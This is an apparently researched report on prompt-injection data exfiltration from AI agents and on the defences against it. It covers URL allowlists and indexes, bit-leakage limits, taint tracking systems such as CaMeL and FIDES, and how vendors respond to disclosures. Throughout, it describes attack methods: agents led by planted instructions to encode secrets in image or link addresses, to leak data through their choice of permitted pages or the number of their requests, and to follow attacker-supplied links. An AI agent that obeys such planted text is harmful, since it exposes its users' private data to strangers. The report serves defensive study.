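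Rehberger had reported these gaps in October 2024, and some still worked later, when he used one to extract a user's recent chat history. He asked OpenAI to publish its list of approved domains and let business customers manage their own. OpenAI instead strengthened the check around August 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In January 2026, OpenAI explained the change in a blog post and a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

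The new check depends on whether the exact address was already public, no longer on whether its domain has a good reputation. OpenAI reasons that an address that became public independently of any user's conversation is much less likely to contain that user's private data. To find public addresses, it uses a crawler, a program that browses the web and records the pages it finds, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts.

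When an agent wants to load a page or an image, the software looks for the exact address in this index:

1. If the address is there, the agent can load it automatically.
2. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user and waits for a decision.

For Nora's assistant, an installer's public price list would probably be in the index. The address the reviewer wanted, with Nora's budget added, would not be, because nobody had published an address containing that figure in that place. This check is much more reliable than a filter that searches addresses for secrets, because the software doesn't need to recognise the number as a budget, or even as private.

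The crawler is separate from ChatGPT. If the index instead recorded every address that ChatGPT users visited, an address containing one user's private data could get into it and then look public. Redirects also matter less than they do with a domain list, because a permitted address contains no private data for the first server to pass on when it forwards the request.

Addresses that the user types are an exception. As Rehberger understands the system, ChatGPT treats them as safe for the rest of the chat. That is sensible when the user deliberately chose the address, but it doesn't protect someone who pastes a stranger's text without reading it.

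When ChatGPT can't verify an address, it may show the user the address and a warning that the link could share information from the conversation. OpenAI calls the wider system Safe Url. In March 2026, OpenAI said that Safe Url also covered pages and bookmarks opened in Atlas, its browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak had exploited. Small applications that ChatGPT creates or runs have a related protection, a sandbox that detects unexpected connections and asks the user for consent.

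OpenAI says the check is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address of something it fetches. The check doesn't establish that a page is accurate, that its owner is honest or that the page is free of planted instructions. The index can include an attacker's page because the crawler records public pages without checking whether they are trustworthy. Data can also leak without being in an address, as it did in the pull request that exposed a GitHub user's salary.

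A good check also protects only the products that use it. Rehberger warned that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the new check. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes an example that soon followed in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the company had just extended to everyday office work. Codex displayed an image that sent a user's e-mails to a Google form, as in the Superhuman leak. PromptArmor reported the leak on April 21, 2026, almost three months after OpenAI's blog post, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published on May 21. An exact-address check on images would presumably have stopped it, since an address containing the user's e-mails could not already have been public.

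### Claude's rule on addresses already supplied

Anthropic's fetch tool for Claude, released in September 2025, restricts addresses by checking whether they have already appeared in the conversation, rather than by consulting an index of the web. The tool can open an address that the user supplied or that a search returned, but not one that appears only in Claude's own output.

The reasoning is the same as for the rule OpenAI adopted after ShadowLeak. An address the attacker wrote before seeing the data can't contain it. If Claude adds the data, the result is an address that hasn't appeared before. The tool can detect this just by comparing two pieces of text, and it refuses to open the address.

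Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, welcomed the ban on addresses that Claude composes, but thought the tool accepted addresses from too many sources. It accepted any address in a user's message, and many developers build that message by combining the user's request with text from e-mails or documents, so a stranger's address would look as if the user had supplied it. Willison thought developers could get much stronger protection by also using a domain allowlist, if they could find domains that were truly safe.

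The tool also accepted links on pages that Claude had already fetched. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how Ayush Paul exploited this in the ordinary Claude chat. Paul's website got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links Claude chose to follow. Claude had these details from its memory of earlier chats. The site had supplied every address, so Claude never broke the rule.

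Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the chat's fetch tool from following links found on fetched pages. The company told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward.

Developers who build their own agents have to make this change themselves. According to *網頁擷取工具*, Anthropic's Chinese documentation for its web fetch tool, the programming interface still accepted links from fetched pages by default in November 2026, though developers can turn this off with a setting. By default, the interface also accepts addresses in the results of a developer's own tools, and some tools repeat text that Claude gave them. The documentation explains how to exclude those tools.

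Managed Agents has followed the rule about earlier appearances only since October 7, 2026. It is stricter about tools, because an address in a tool's output counts only if it came from a web search or a fetched page. But it also accepts links on fetched pages. A company could therefore read about the fix to Claude's chat and wrongly assume that its own agent works the same way.

In the programming interface, the fetch tool also refuses an address that appears to include a password or access key, unless the same credential is in the operator's instructions or the text of a user's message. Like other scans for secrets, this check wouldn't recognise Nora's budget.

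### How much can still leak

Both companies' rules stop the model from writing data into an address, but an attacker may still learn something from which permitted address the agent opens. Rehberger pointed this out in 2023, and he says OpenAI's paper acknowledges it.

Suppose the agent can open any of *N* permitted addresses whose visitors the attacker can see. One request can then distinguish at most *N* possibilities. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a request conveys at most

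log₂ *N* bits.

An agent that makes *k* requests can produce at most *N*ᵏ different sequences, so the requests convey at most *k* × log₂ *N* bits. Their timing, or the agent's choice to make no requests, could add a little more.

With 1,000 permitted addresses, each request can carry just under 10 bits. If the model could write any address of up to 250 characters, the limit for Anthropic's fetch tool, using 64 different characters, one request could carry up to 1,500 bits. An attacker limited to the permitted addresses would need about 150 requests to get that much. Publishing more pages helps the attacker little, because each extra bit per request requires doubling the number of addresses.

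The rules therefore protect long documents much better than short secrets. Sending out a whole mailbox would take a huge number of requests, which would probably look strange to anyone monitoring the agent. But a six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits, and whether someone has received mail from a cancer clinic is a single bit, so leaking either would take far fewer requests.

These figures are upper limits because the model has to follow the attacker's scheme without mistakes. The small model in Silent Egress often failed when the instructions asked for several requests. Rehberger also notes that browsers keep copies of recently loaded content and that requests can arrive out of order, both of which make the attacker's log harder to interpret.

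Limiting the number of requests an agent can make reduces how much data can leak. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack in which ChatGPT would open only ten addresses per prompt, so the researchers could extract only ten characters each time. They added that making so many requests took longer, which gave the user more chance to notice and stop ChatGPT. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum number of fetches per turn, meaning the agent's work on one request from the user, but there is no default maximum. With 1,000 addresses and a limit of five fetches, at most about 50 bits could leak in a turn, but more could leak over the many turns of a long conversation.

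Rehberger suggests two ways to stop an agent from contacting the same address repeatedly. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it for repeat requests, so the server would receive only the first one. Or it could refuse to open the same full address twice in one session. Rehberger had not checked whether OpenAI already did either.

The benefit of barring repeat requests depends on how many addresses the attacker has. With eight addresses and eight requests, an agent that can repeat addresses could convey up to 24 bits. Without repeats, it can only change the order of the eight addresses, which gives 40,320 possibilities, or about 15 bits. With 1,000 addresses and ten requests, barring repeats lowers the limit only from 99.7 bits to 99.6. The rule is easy to apply and worth having, but it barely limits an attacker with a large website.

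### What the limits cost in ordinary browsing

If Nora's assistant could open only the three installers' websites, it couldn't look for a fourth installer or check whether a boiler had been recalled. A short allowlist suits an agent with a narrow job, such as reading a single supplier's catalogue. An assistant for general research needs far more of the web, and someone has to examine each domain the operator adds.

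OpenAI says it doesn't rely on a list of well-known sites partly because people also visit many less popular ones. A strict list would produce frequent warnings, and users would learn to click through them without reading. An index of exact addresses permits far more websites but still excludes many legitimate pages. It may not yet contain an article published this morning, and it shouldn't contain the private link to a document that a colleague has shared, or a page of search results for an unusual question.

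Anthropic's rule blocks other kinds of work. Claude's chat can read the contents page of an online manual but can't follow its links to the chapters unless the user supplies the addresses or a search returns them. In Managed Agents, addresses in an attached document don't count as supplied, so an agent asked to check the sources in an attached report can't open the links until the user copies them into a message or a search finds them.

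When software can't verify an address, it can ask the user instead of blocking a page that may be legitimate. But the protection then depends on the user noticing something wrong in a long web address. OpenAI's warning displays the address, so Nora might spot her budget in it. But she might also approve it to finish her comparison, just as most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

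Some users would rather accept the restrictions. Willison reported in 2026 that OpenAI offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests to prevent the last step of a leak. Since October 20, 2026, administrators of organisations that use Anthropic's developer platform have been able to turn off web fetching for everyone or limit it to domains they choose. A company whose agents work mainly with confidential files may lose little from such limits, but one that uses them for research would lose much of what it pays for.

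## Can a system track where data came from and block unsafe flows?

An allowlist treats two requests to the same server alike, even if one contains Nora's budget and the other only the name of a boiler. It also can't stop a leak within a permitted service, as when an agent copied a GitHub user's salary from a private project to a public one. To tell leaks from safe requests, software must track where data came from and who may see it. Taint tracking does this by attaching labels to data and passing them on to everything made from it.

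### Taint tracking in ordinary programs

Security engineers developed taint tracking long before AI agents. The tracker marks data from a chosen source and copies the mark whenever the program copies the data or calculates something from it. Before the program does anything risky, the tracker checks for the mark. Websites can use this check to keep a visitor's text out of a database command. TaintDroid, a research system for phones, used taint tracking to follow private data through apps as they ran.

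In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted the method to AI agents. They used a mathematical model of labels that dates back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's work in 1976.

A language model makes tracking harder because its output doesn't show which passages in the context influenced it. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that every passage did, and give the output the labels of everything in the context.

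### Integrity and confidentiality labels

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records who could have influenced the data, and at its simplest is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Nora's request is trusted, while a stranger's e-mail is untrusted. The confidentiality label records who may read the data. It can be "public" or "secret", or it can list people, such as an e-mail's sender and recipients.

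A result inherits the most restrictive labels of its inputs. It is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If the set of people *R*₁ may read one document and *R*₂ may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂,

the people in both sets.

Before the agent sends anything out, the harness checks two conditions:

- Untrusted content did not influence the choice of action or recipient.
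- Every recipient may read the data. If *S* is the set of recipients and *R* the set of permitted readers, this means *S* ⊆ *R*.

The harness makes this check by comparing labels, so a persuasive e-mail has no effect on it.

### An e-mail and a price list

Suppose Nora uses an agent at work to summarize an e-mail from an outside supplier and then to send a confidential price list to her colleague Tom. The supplier must not see the list.

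| Step | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nora asks for a summary of the e-mail | Trusted | Anyone |
| The harness fetches the e-mail and stores it outside the main model's context | Untrusted | Nora and the supplier |
| A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary, and the harness shows it to Nora | Untrusted | Nora and the supplier |
| Nora asks the agent to send the price list to Tom | Trusted | Anyone |
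| The harness finds the price list | Trusted | Nora and Tom |

The main model now requests a call to send the list to Tom. Only Nora's requests influenced that choice, and Tom may read the list, so the harness sends it.

Now suppose the main model reads the e-mail itself, and the supplier has planted instructions in it to reply with the price list. The model follows them and requests the call. But its context is now untrusted, and the supplier isn't one of the list's readers. The call fails both conditions, so the harness blocks it.

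In this second case, the harness would also block Nora's own request to send the list to Tom. The e-mail is still in the context, so the harness can't rule out that it influenced the model's choice.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these refusals by letting a sending tool run if either condition holds. The agent could then send Tom the list even after the model had read the e-mail, as long as the harness attached the original file with its own label. At worst, a planted instruction could make the agent send Tom a copy he didn't need. Nora could also have the list sent to an outside accountant if she asked before the model read anything untrusted, since she presumably meant to share it.

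Labels can also catch accidental leaks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent answering a user's e-mail. One colleague has sent the user early sales figures, and another, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about sales. Once the agent has read both messages, only the user may read anything it writes, so the harness won't send the reply without asking the user.

### A planner and a reader

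In the example, Nora's request to send the list succeeded because the main model never saw the e-mail. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use. Another, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. The harness stores the reader's answers under names such as "summary 1". The planner can ask the harness to display or send "summary 1" without seeing its contents.

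*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, have the reader extract the address and send the document there. But if an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the document to the wrong person while following the correct plan.

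The split therefore protects the plan's control flow (which steps the agent takes and in what order) but not the data flow (the values passed from one step to the next).

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", to protect both. It works in five steps:

1. The planner sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of the language Python.
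2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the reader, which has to answer in a set format, such as an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and works out the tags of any value derived from others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

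CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, though they differ from the capabilities Hardy favoured, which grant the right to use a file. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each policy as a small Python function that returns a decision and the reason for it. For Bob's document, the policy would detect that the recipient's address came from the notes. If the address weren't already trusted, the system could ask the user before sending anything.

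Planted text can't add a step to the plan, because the planner finishes the plan before the agent reads anything. The text can only change values, and the policies check those before a tool uses them. This protection depends on the user's request containing no planted text, so someone who pastes in a stranger's paragraph loses it. It also assumes that some tools' outputs can be trusted and that someone writes and maintains correct policies. Even if all these assumptions hold, an attacker can make the reader write a false summary.

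### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES ("Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System"), has a planner that chooses one step at a time, so it can adapt to some of what the agent finds. After each tool call, the harness compares the label of each part of the result with the label of the planner's context. It shows the planner the parts that wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive and replaces the others with variables, names that stand for the hidden text. For instance, if the record of when messages arrived is trusted, the planner could see the times but not the subject lines.

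The planner can use a variable in a tool call without seeing its contents. The harness fills in the text and checks its label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while letting the message include untrusted text, such as a summary of a web page.

Sometimes the planner needs the contents of a variable. It can open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's labels, which restricts later calls. Or it can have the reader answer a question about the contents in a limited format. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants a calendar event if any of three e-mails asks for a meeting. The reader answers yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. If it is yes, the reader extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without opening it. Planted text could still cause a false event, but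 a yes-or-no answer cannot carry new instructions to the planner.

FIDES records an answer's format in the answer's label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer, which conveys one bit, from an untrusted source but refuse free text from it.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that data can't flow directly into a place whose readers aren't allowed to see it. The proof assumes correct labels, and FIDES also treats the user's messages, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted.

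### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. An ordinary agent carried out the attacker's task 152 times. With its policy checks off, FIDES did so 21 times, because the planner could still open variables and follow instructions in them. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real success.

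The zero result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but weak evidence that an operator would get the labels right. The researchers gave an "untrusted" label to every field where AgentDojo plants an attack, and no operator has a list of where attacks will appear.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed with no attack under way.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
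|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden from the planner | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables restored much of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel. Most travel tools could already run in an untrusted context, and the variables often confused GPT-4o. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Part of the loss therefore came from GPT-4o's mistakes, and stronger models should reduce it.

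Published results agree that CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks but disagree about how many ordinary tasks it completes. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), an early version of Google DeepMind's paper, since revised, reported that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL's published code, none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks on a wider set that included AgentDojo's.

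The two low figures come from developers of competing systems, and *SecureClaw*'s testers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up. A different planner model or stricter policies could also explain part of the gap. Still, two separate tests found a large loss, so an operator should measure the loss on their own tasks before relying on the higher figures. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks but didn't stop every attack.

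### Six design patterns

CaMeL and FIDES try to support many kinds of task. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building narrower agents, designed so that untrusted input cannot trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

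| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Planted text in the results has no effect, but the agent can't use the results either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | An attacker can change what a call contains, such as the text of an e-mail |
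| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no | A document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | A planner uses the tools, and a reader without tools handles untrusted text | An attacker can change the values the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | An attacker can change values, within what the policies allow |
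| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Planted text can still act through whatever stays in the context |

Map-reduce limits the damage a malicious file can do by giving each model a narrow task. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and e-mail them to the accounts department. If one model read every file, a single malicious file could make it send other documents elsewhere. If a separate model checks each file, a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake one.

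Developers can also combine the patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply them to ten kinds of agent, and consider three of the six patterns for an e-mail and calendar assistant. They also advise keeping ordinary precautions such as sandboxes, because most of the patterns leave an attacker some influence.

### Labels that spread too far

Agents scored 20% on Slack tasks because labels spread. The tasks often required reading colleagues' messages or web pages, and one untrusted item made the whole context untrusted. Most actions after that broke a policy. Confidentiality labels spread in the same way, since each new document can shorten the list of people who may read the result but never lengthen it.

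Costa and colleagues mention a way to reverse some of this. Software can work out which passages the model's answer depended on, generate the answer again from those passages alone, and label the new answer based on them. They left this method out of FIDES for simplicity.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, built a successor called PRUDENTIA that gives the planner the labels and policies. The planner can then take them into account, for instance by not opening a variable just before it has to send a message. If it needs the variable's text, it can ask the user to vouch for it. When a harmless e-mail labelled untrusted lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the e-mail once instead of approving ten separate actions.

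They also argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of label tracking. Many products ask a person to approve every consequential action, so a fair comparison should count how often each system needs approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that always needed approval for such actions completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking for approval. FIDES completed 50.1% this way, and PRUDENTIA completed 59.1%.

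This answer is persuasive for products that already ask for approval, but much less so for agents that run unattended. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person would reject an attacker's action, but most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's planner could have handled Nora's boiler comparison. It would have planned to open three websites, have the reader compare them with her budget and show her the result. No step would have opened the reviewer's address. Rahman and Kim's small agent with a separate planner and reader also leaked nothing.

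But suppose Nora had asked the agent to follow up on anything worrying in the reviews. The planner would have to choose its next steps without knowing what the reviews contained. In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depended on the data in about 5% of office tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it asks, such as making a payment. FIDES is designed to block these tasks, because the harness can't tell a genuine request in a file from a planted one.

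*Agent-Sentry* found the same limit in CaMeL. CaMeL completed no tasks with three agents, which handled GitHub projects, shopping and daily errands, because its planner couldn't work out the full flow of data in advance. These are common uses for an agent, so these failures matter more than the average score suggests.

### Leaks through the choice of action

Labels, like the rules on web addresses, don't stop an observer from learning something by seeing which permitted page an agent opens. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that explicit secrecy doesn't cover such leaks.

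The number of actions an agent takes can also leak private data. Tallam and Miller describe a plan that repeats a harmless request as many times as a private number specifies, so anyone who can read the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests. They add that an error that occurs only under some private condition leaks one bit each time, and that the time a task takes can also leak information.

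A stricter property, non-interference, would block these indirect flows between tool calls. Costa and colleagues rejected it because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. For example, Nora's assistant couldn't open a website after reading her mail. CaMeL's planner writes the plan before it encounters planted text, so an attacker can't add a revealing pattern to it, but an innocent request may itself require such a pattern.

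### Paraphrase, memory and records

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that taint tracking designed for ordinary programs misses much of how agents use information. A model can reword a private fact, let it influence a decision without repeating it, or save it to memory and use it in a later session. The paper's tracker, NeuroTaint, looks for all three. In 400 test scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, it detected flows from a source to a risky action substantially better than a FIDES-style tracker.

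A system that labels everything the model writes doesn't have to recognise paraphrases, but it must store the labels with the text. If a memory feature saved only the text, rules planted by an attack like ZombieAgent could return in the next session looking like the user's own notes.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines broad labels with a closer check. The software keeps a list of every private record that might have affected a message. Before the message goes out, a checker compares it with those records, looking for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies. This should let through more harmless messages than labels alone would. However, the checker is a prompted model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it, as with other models that judge text.

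A fuller record would also help someone investigate a leak. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes execution provenance, a graph that links an agent's documents, tool calls, memories and decisions. An investigator could use it to trace the request that leaked Nora's budget back to the review that prompted it, which an ordinary log of addresses can't show. The researchers reviewed 71 works and found little about protecting such records from alteration.

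### Screenshots as untrusted input

A screenshot mixes the website's own buttons with advertisements and strangers' comments, so the harness can't simply label each part as it can the fields of an e-mail. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole screen as untrusted and lets only the reader model see it.

The planner never saw the screen, so it had to plan in advance for what might appear. The plan had the reader describe the screen, compared the description with what the planner had expected, and then chose a prepared action. Plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

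The researchers report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed 62 of 109 tasks by this measure, but only 31 on the first attempt. The first-attempt result is probably more relevant to a user who wants a task done once.

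The version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it gave the planner the whole history again at every step.

Planted instructions could not add actions to the plan, but an altered screen could make the reader report something false and send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan. The researchers added checks that did not reliably stop this. They used no policies on data, because a click at a given point on the screen could mean anything from closing a window to making a purchase.

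Agents that receive a web page as structured text are easier to protect. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, hiding everything the sites' users had written from its planner. Planted text diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the site and model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. The tasks suited it, though, because the planner could post a comment or vote for a post without reading the text hidden from it.

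Developers can't rely on another model to do the labelling. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which continues the work on planners and readers, refers to experiments in which language models did not label untrusted content reliably.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks policies at each tool call, so it may do a lot of work before it reaches a call it has to refuse. CaMeLoT, an addition by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the agent could take, including the labels on each path. A model checker, a standard tool for verifying hardware and software, then searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one where an untrusted value becomes a message's recipient. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the problem to the planner, which can revise the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject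 some safe plans. CaMeL still has to check anything that depends on values unknown until the plan runs.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language to enforce similar limits. The agent writes its actions in Scala, and private data arrives in a sealed container. The agent's code can process the data, for instance by having an isolated model summarise it, but only with operations that can't write a file or contact the network, and the result stays sealed. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks these rules.

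This design doesn't require a trusted main model, whereas CaMeL and FIDES rely on trusted planners. To steal a sealed document, even a malicious model would have to write code that passes the compiler's check. The protection still depends on a correct compiler and tool library, and on someone deciding which documents to seal.

### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, included FIDES as an experimental feature. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a reader, which requires a second model call.

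Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger's report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. If the main model can see the report's text, it may follow the instructions and read the file. The context then becomes private, and because the comment tool accepts only public data, the framework blocks the comment or asks a person whether to allow it.

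Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental label checks, which users have to turn on, to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results. According to Microsoft, these labels stop the kind of leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because an agent that has read an untrusted issue and a private project can't post in public. The command-line agent's checks don't yet cover other MCP servers or every tool.

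For each tool on a new server, a developer has to describe the format of the tool's results, write a function that passes labels on, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests that developers could instead infer cautious labels from the short descriptions that many tools already have, such as whether a tool only reads data. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies.

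Labelling mistakes can remove the protection without any visible failure. GitHub's server labels content from private projects as trusted. That is reasonable for code written by colleagues, but it would be wrong if another program copied customers' e-mails into the project, as some companies do with Jira. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from a tool as both trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. With an unlabelled mail tool, a stranger's message would count as trusted and the user's private mail as public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make unlabelled data untrusted by default.

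## What do vendors fix, and what is left to users?

Microsoft's question to developers about unlabelled data is partly about whether the company that builds a product or the customer who sets it up should carry the risk of a leak. Vendors face the same question whenever a researcher reports a leak. If a vendor accepts the report as a vulnerability, it normally fixes the flaw, and it may also publish a CVE record and pay the researcher. If the vendor doesn't accept the report, users have to avoid the leak themselves, often without knowing it exists.

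### Different answers to similar reports

Microsoft has generally treated leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot as its own to fix. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both received CVE numbers and Microsoft's highest severity rating. Microsoft released fixes for three more zero-click leaks, together named ReLeak, on September 17, November 11 and November 15, 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), each began with an e-mail that the employee didn't have to open. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. The researchers knew of no real attacks.

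When Checkmarx reported a leak in Copilot Chat on October 15, 2025, Microsoft responded differently, closing the report on November 4 without fixing anything. In the demonstration, planted instructions made the assistant put a developer's access key for Claude into the address of an image, and the program requested the image without a click. Microsoft replied that the attack needed several non-default user actions, didn't work reliably in every environment, and set off warnings meant to reduce the risk. Microsoft also assumes that people at work review and trust the code they choose to run.

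The need for user actions does distinguish this attack from EchoLeak, which needed only an e-mail and an ordinary question. Checkmarx concedes that getting an agent to read the malicious material can be complicated. The assumption about trusted code is less convincing, because Checkmarx says an online article is enough to carry the instructions, and an article isn't code the developer chose to run. Microsoft did pass the report to its engineers so they could look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users, but Checkmarx's timeline ends there and lists no fix.

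Google gave Checkmarx two reasons that don't quite match for not fixing the one-click link leak in Gemini. It closed the report as infeasible to fix, but wrote in its letter that the problem wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug. Its reward programme covers only flaws that "substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data". Checkmarx finds it acceptable that Google can't fix the leak, but thinks Google should then warn users about it.

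Google listed leaks through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues that it was working to fix, though Willison also quotes a researcher whose report Google had classed as intended behaviour. Under Google's (2023) rules for its AI products, researchers earn nothing for reporting an issue the company already knows about. This saves Google from paying repeatedly for one flaw, but gives researchers less reason to report new variations privately.

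Google built Antigravity on code licensed from another editor, Windsurf, which already had the flaws. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger says he reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025 and found that Antigravity still had them. Google began listing the issues publicly after researchers started to report them. In 2026, the Ghostcommit demonstration still got secrets out of Antigravity, but it used code that the agent wrote rather than the agent's browser, so it doesn't show whether Google fixed the leaks on its list.

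Cursor also called Zenity's attack through Jira a known issue, and advised users to connect only MCP servers that handle trusted content. Users know more than Cursor about which services their company has linked. But vetting MCP servers wouldn't have stopped Ghostcommit, which also worked in Cursor and carried its instructions in a picture inside the project.

xAI was the most dismissive. Rehberger, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, describes how the company's chatbot leaked chat messages through images in the iPhone app of X, the social network. xAI first said it couldn't reproduce the leak and later that it had no practical impact, although three volunteers had reproduced it on their first try. After weeks of questions, xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports as "Informational".

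A day or two after Rehberger published, xAI changed the app so that the first image address no longer included the chat history or username. The app still loaded images from unknown servers, and a separate Grok app released in January 2025 had the same weakness. Researchers at Adversa AI reported another Grok leak on June 3, 2026, and wrote again on August 4 and 10. They had received no reply when SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* appeared. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that the leak still worked on August 20.

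Vendors seem more willing to accept a report when an outsider can reach company data in a hosted product during ordinary use. They are more likely to decline when they can point to something the user chose, such as a file, a connector or a permission. Publicity also appears to matter. After weeks of private discussion, xAI acted within days of a blog post. OpenAI called image display a feature in April 2023 but began to restrict it that December. So a vendor's first answer is a poor guide to whether a leak is serious.

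### Why SearchLeak has several severity ratings

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it 6.5, which counts as medium, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In CVSS, an assessor answers fixed questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

The other published score, 7.5, differs in one answer. Microsoft recorded that the attack needs the user to do something. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* (2026) lists the 7.5 score with the same answers as Microsoft's, except that the user doesn't have to do anything. For a flaw like this one, version 3.1 of CVSS adds two parts. The first measures the harm. SearchLeak could expose confidential data but not alter or destroy it, which gives

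6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60.

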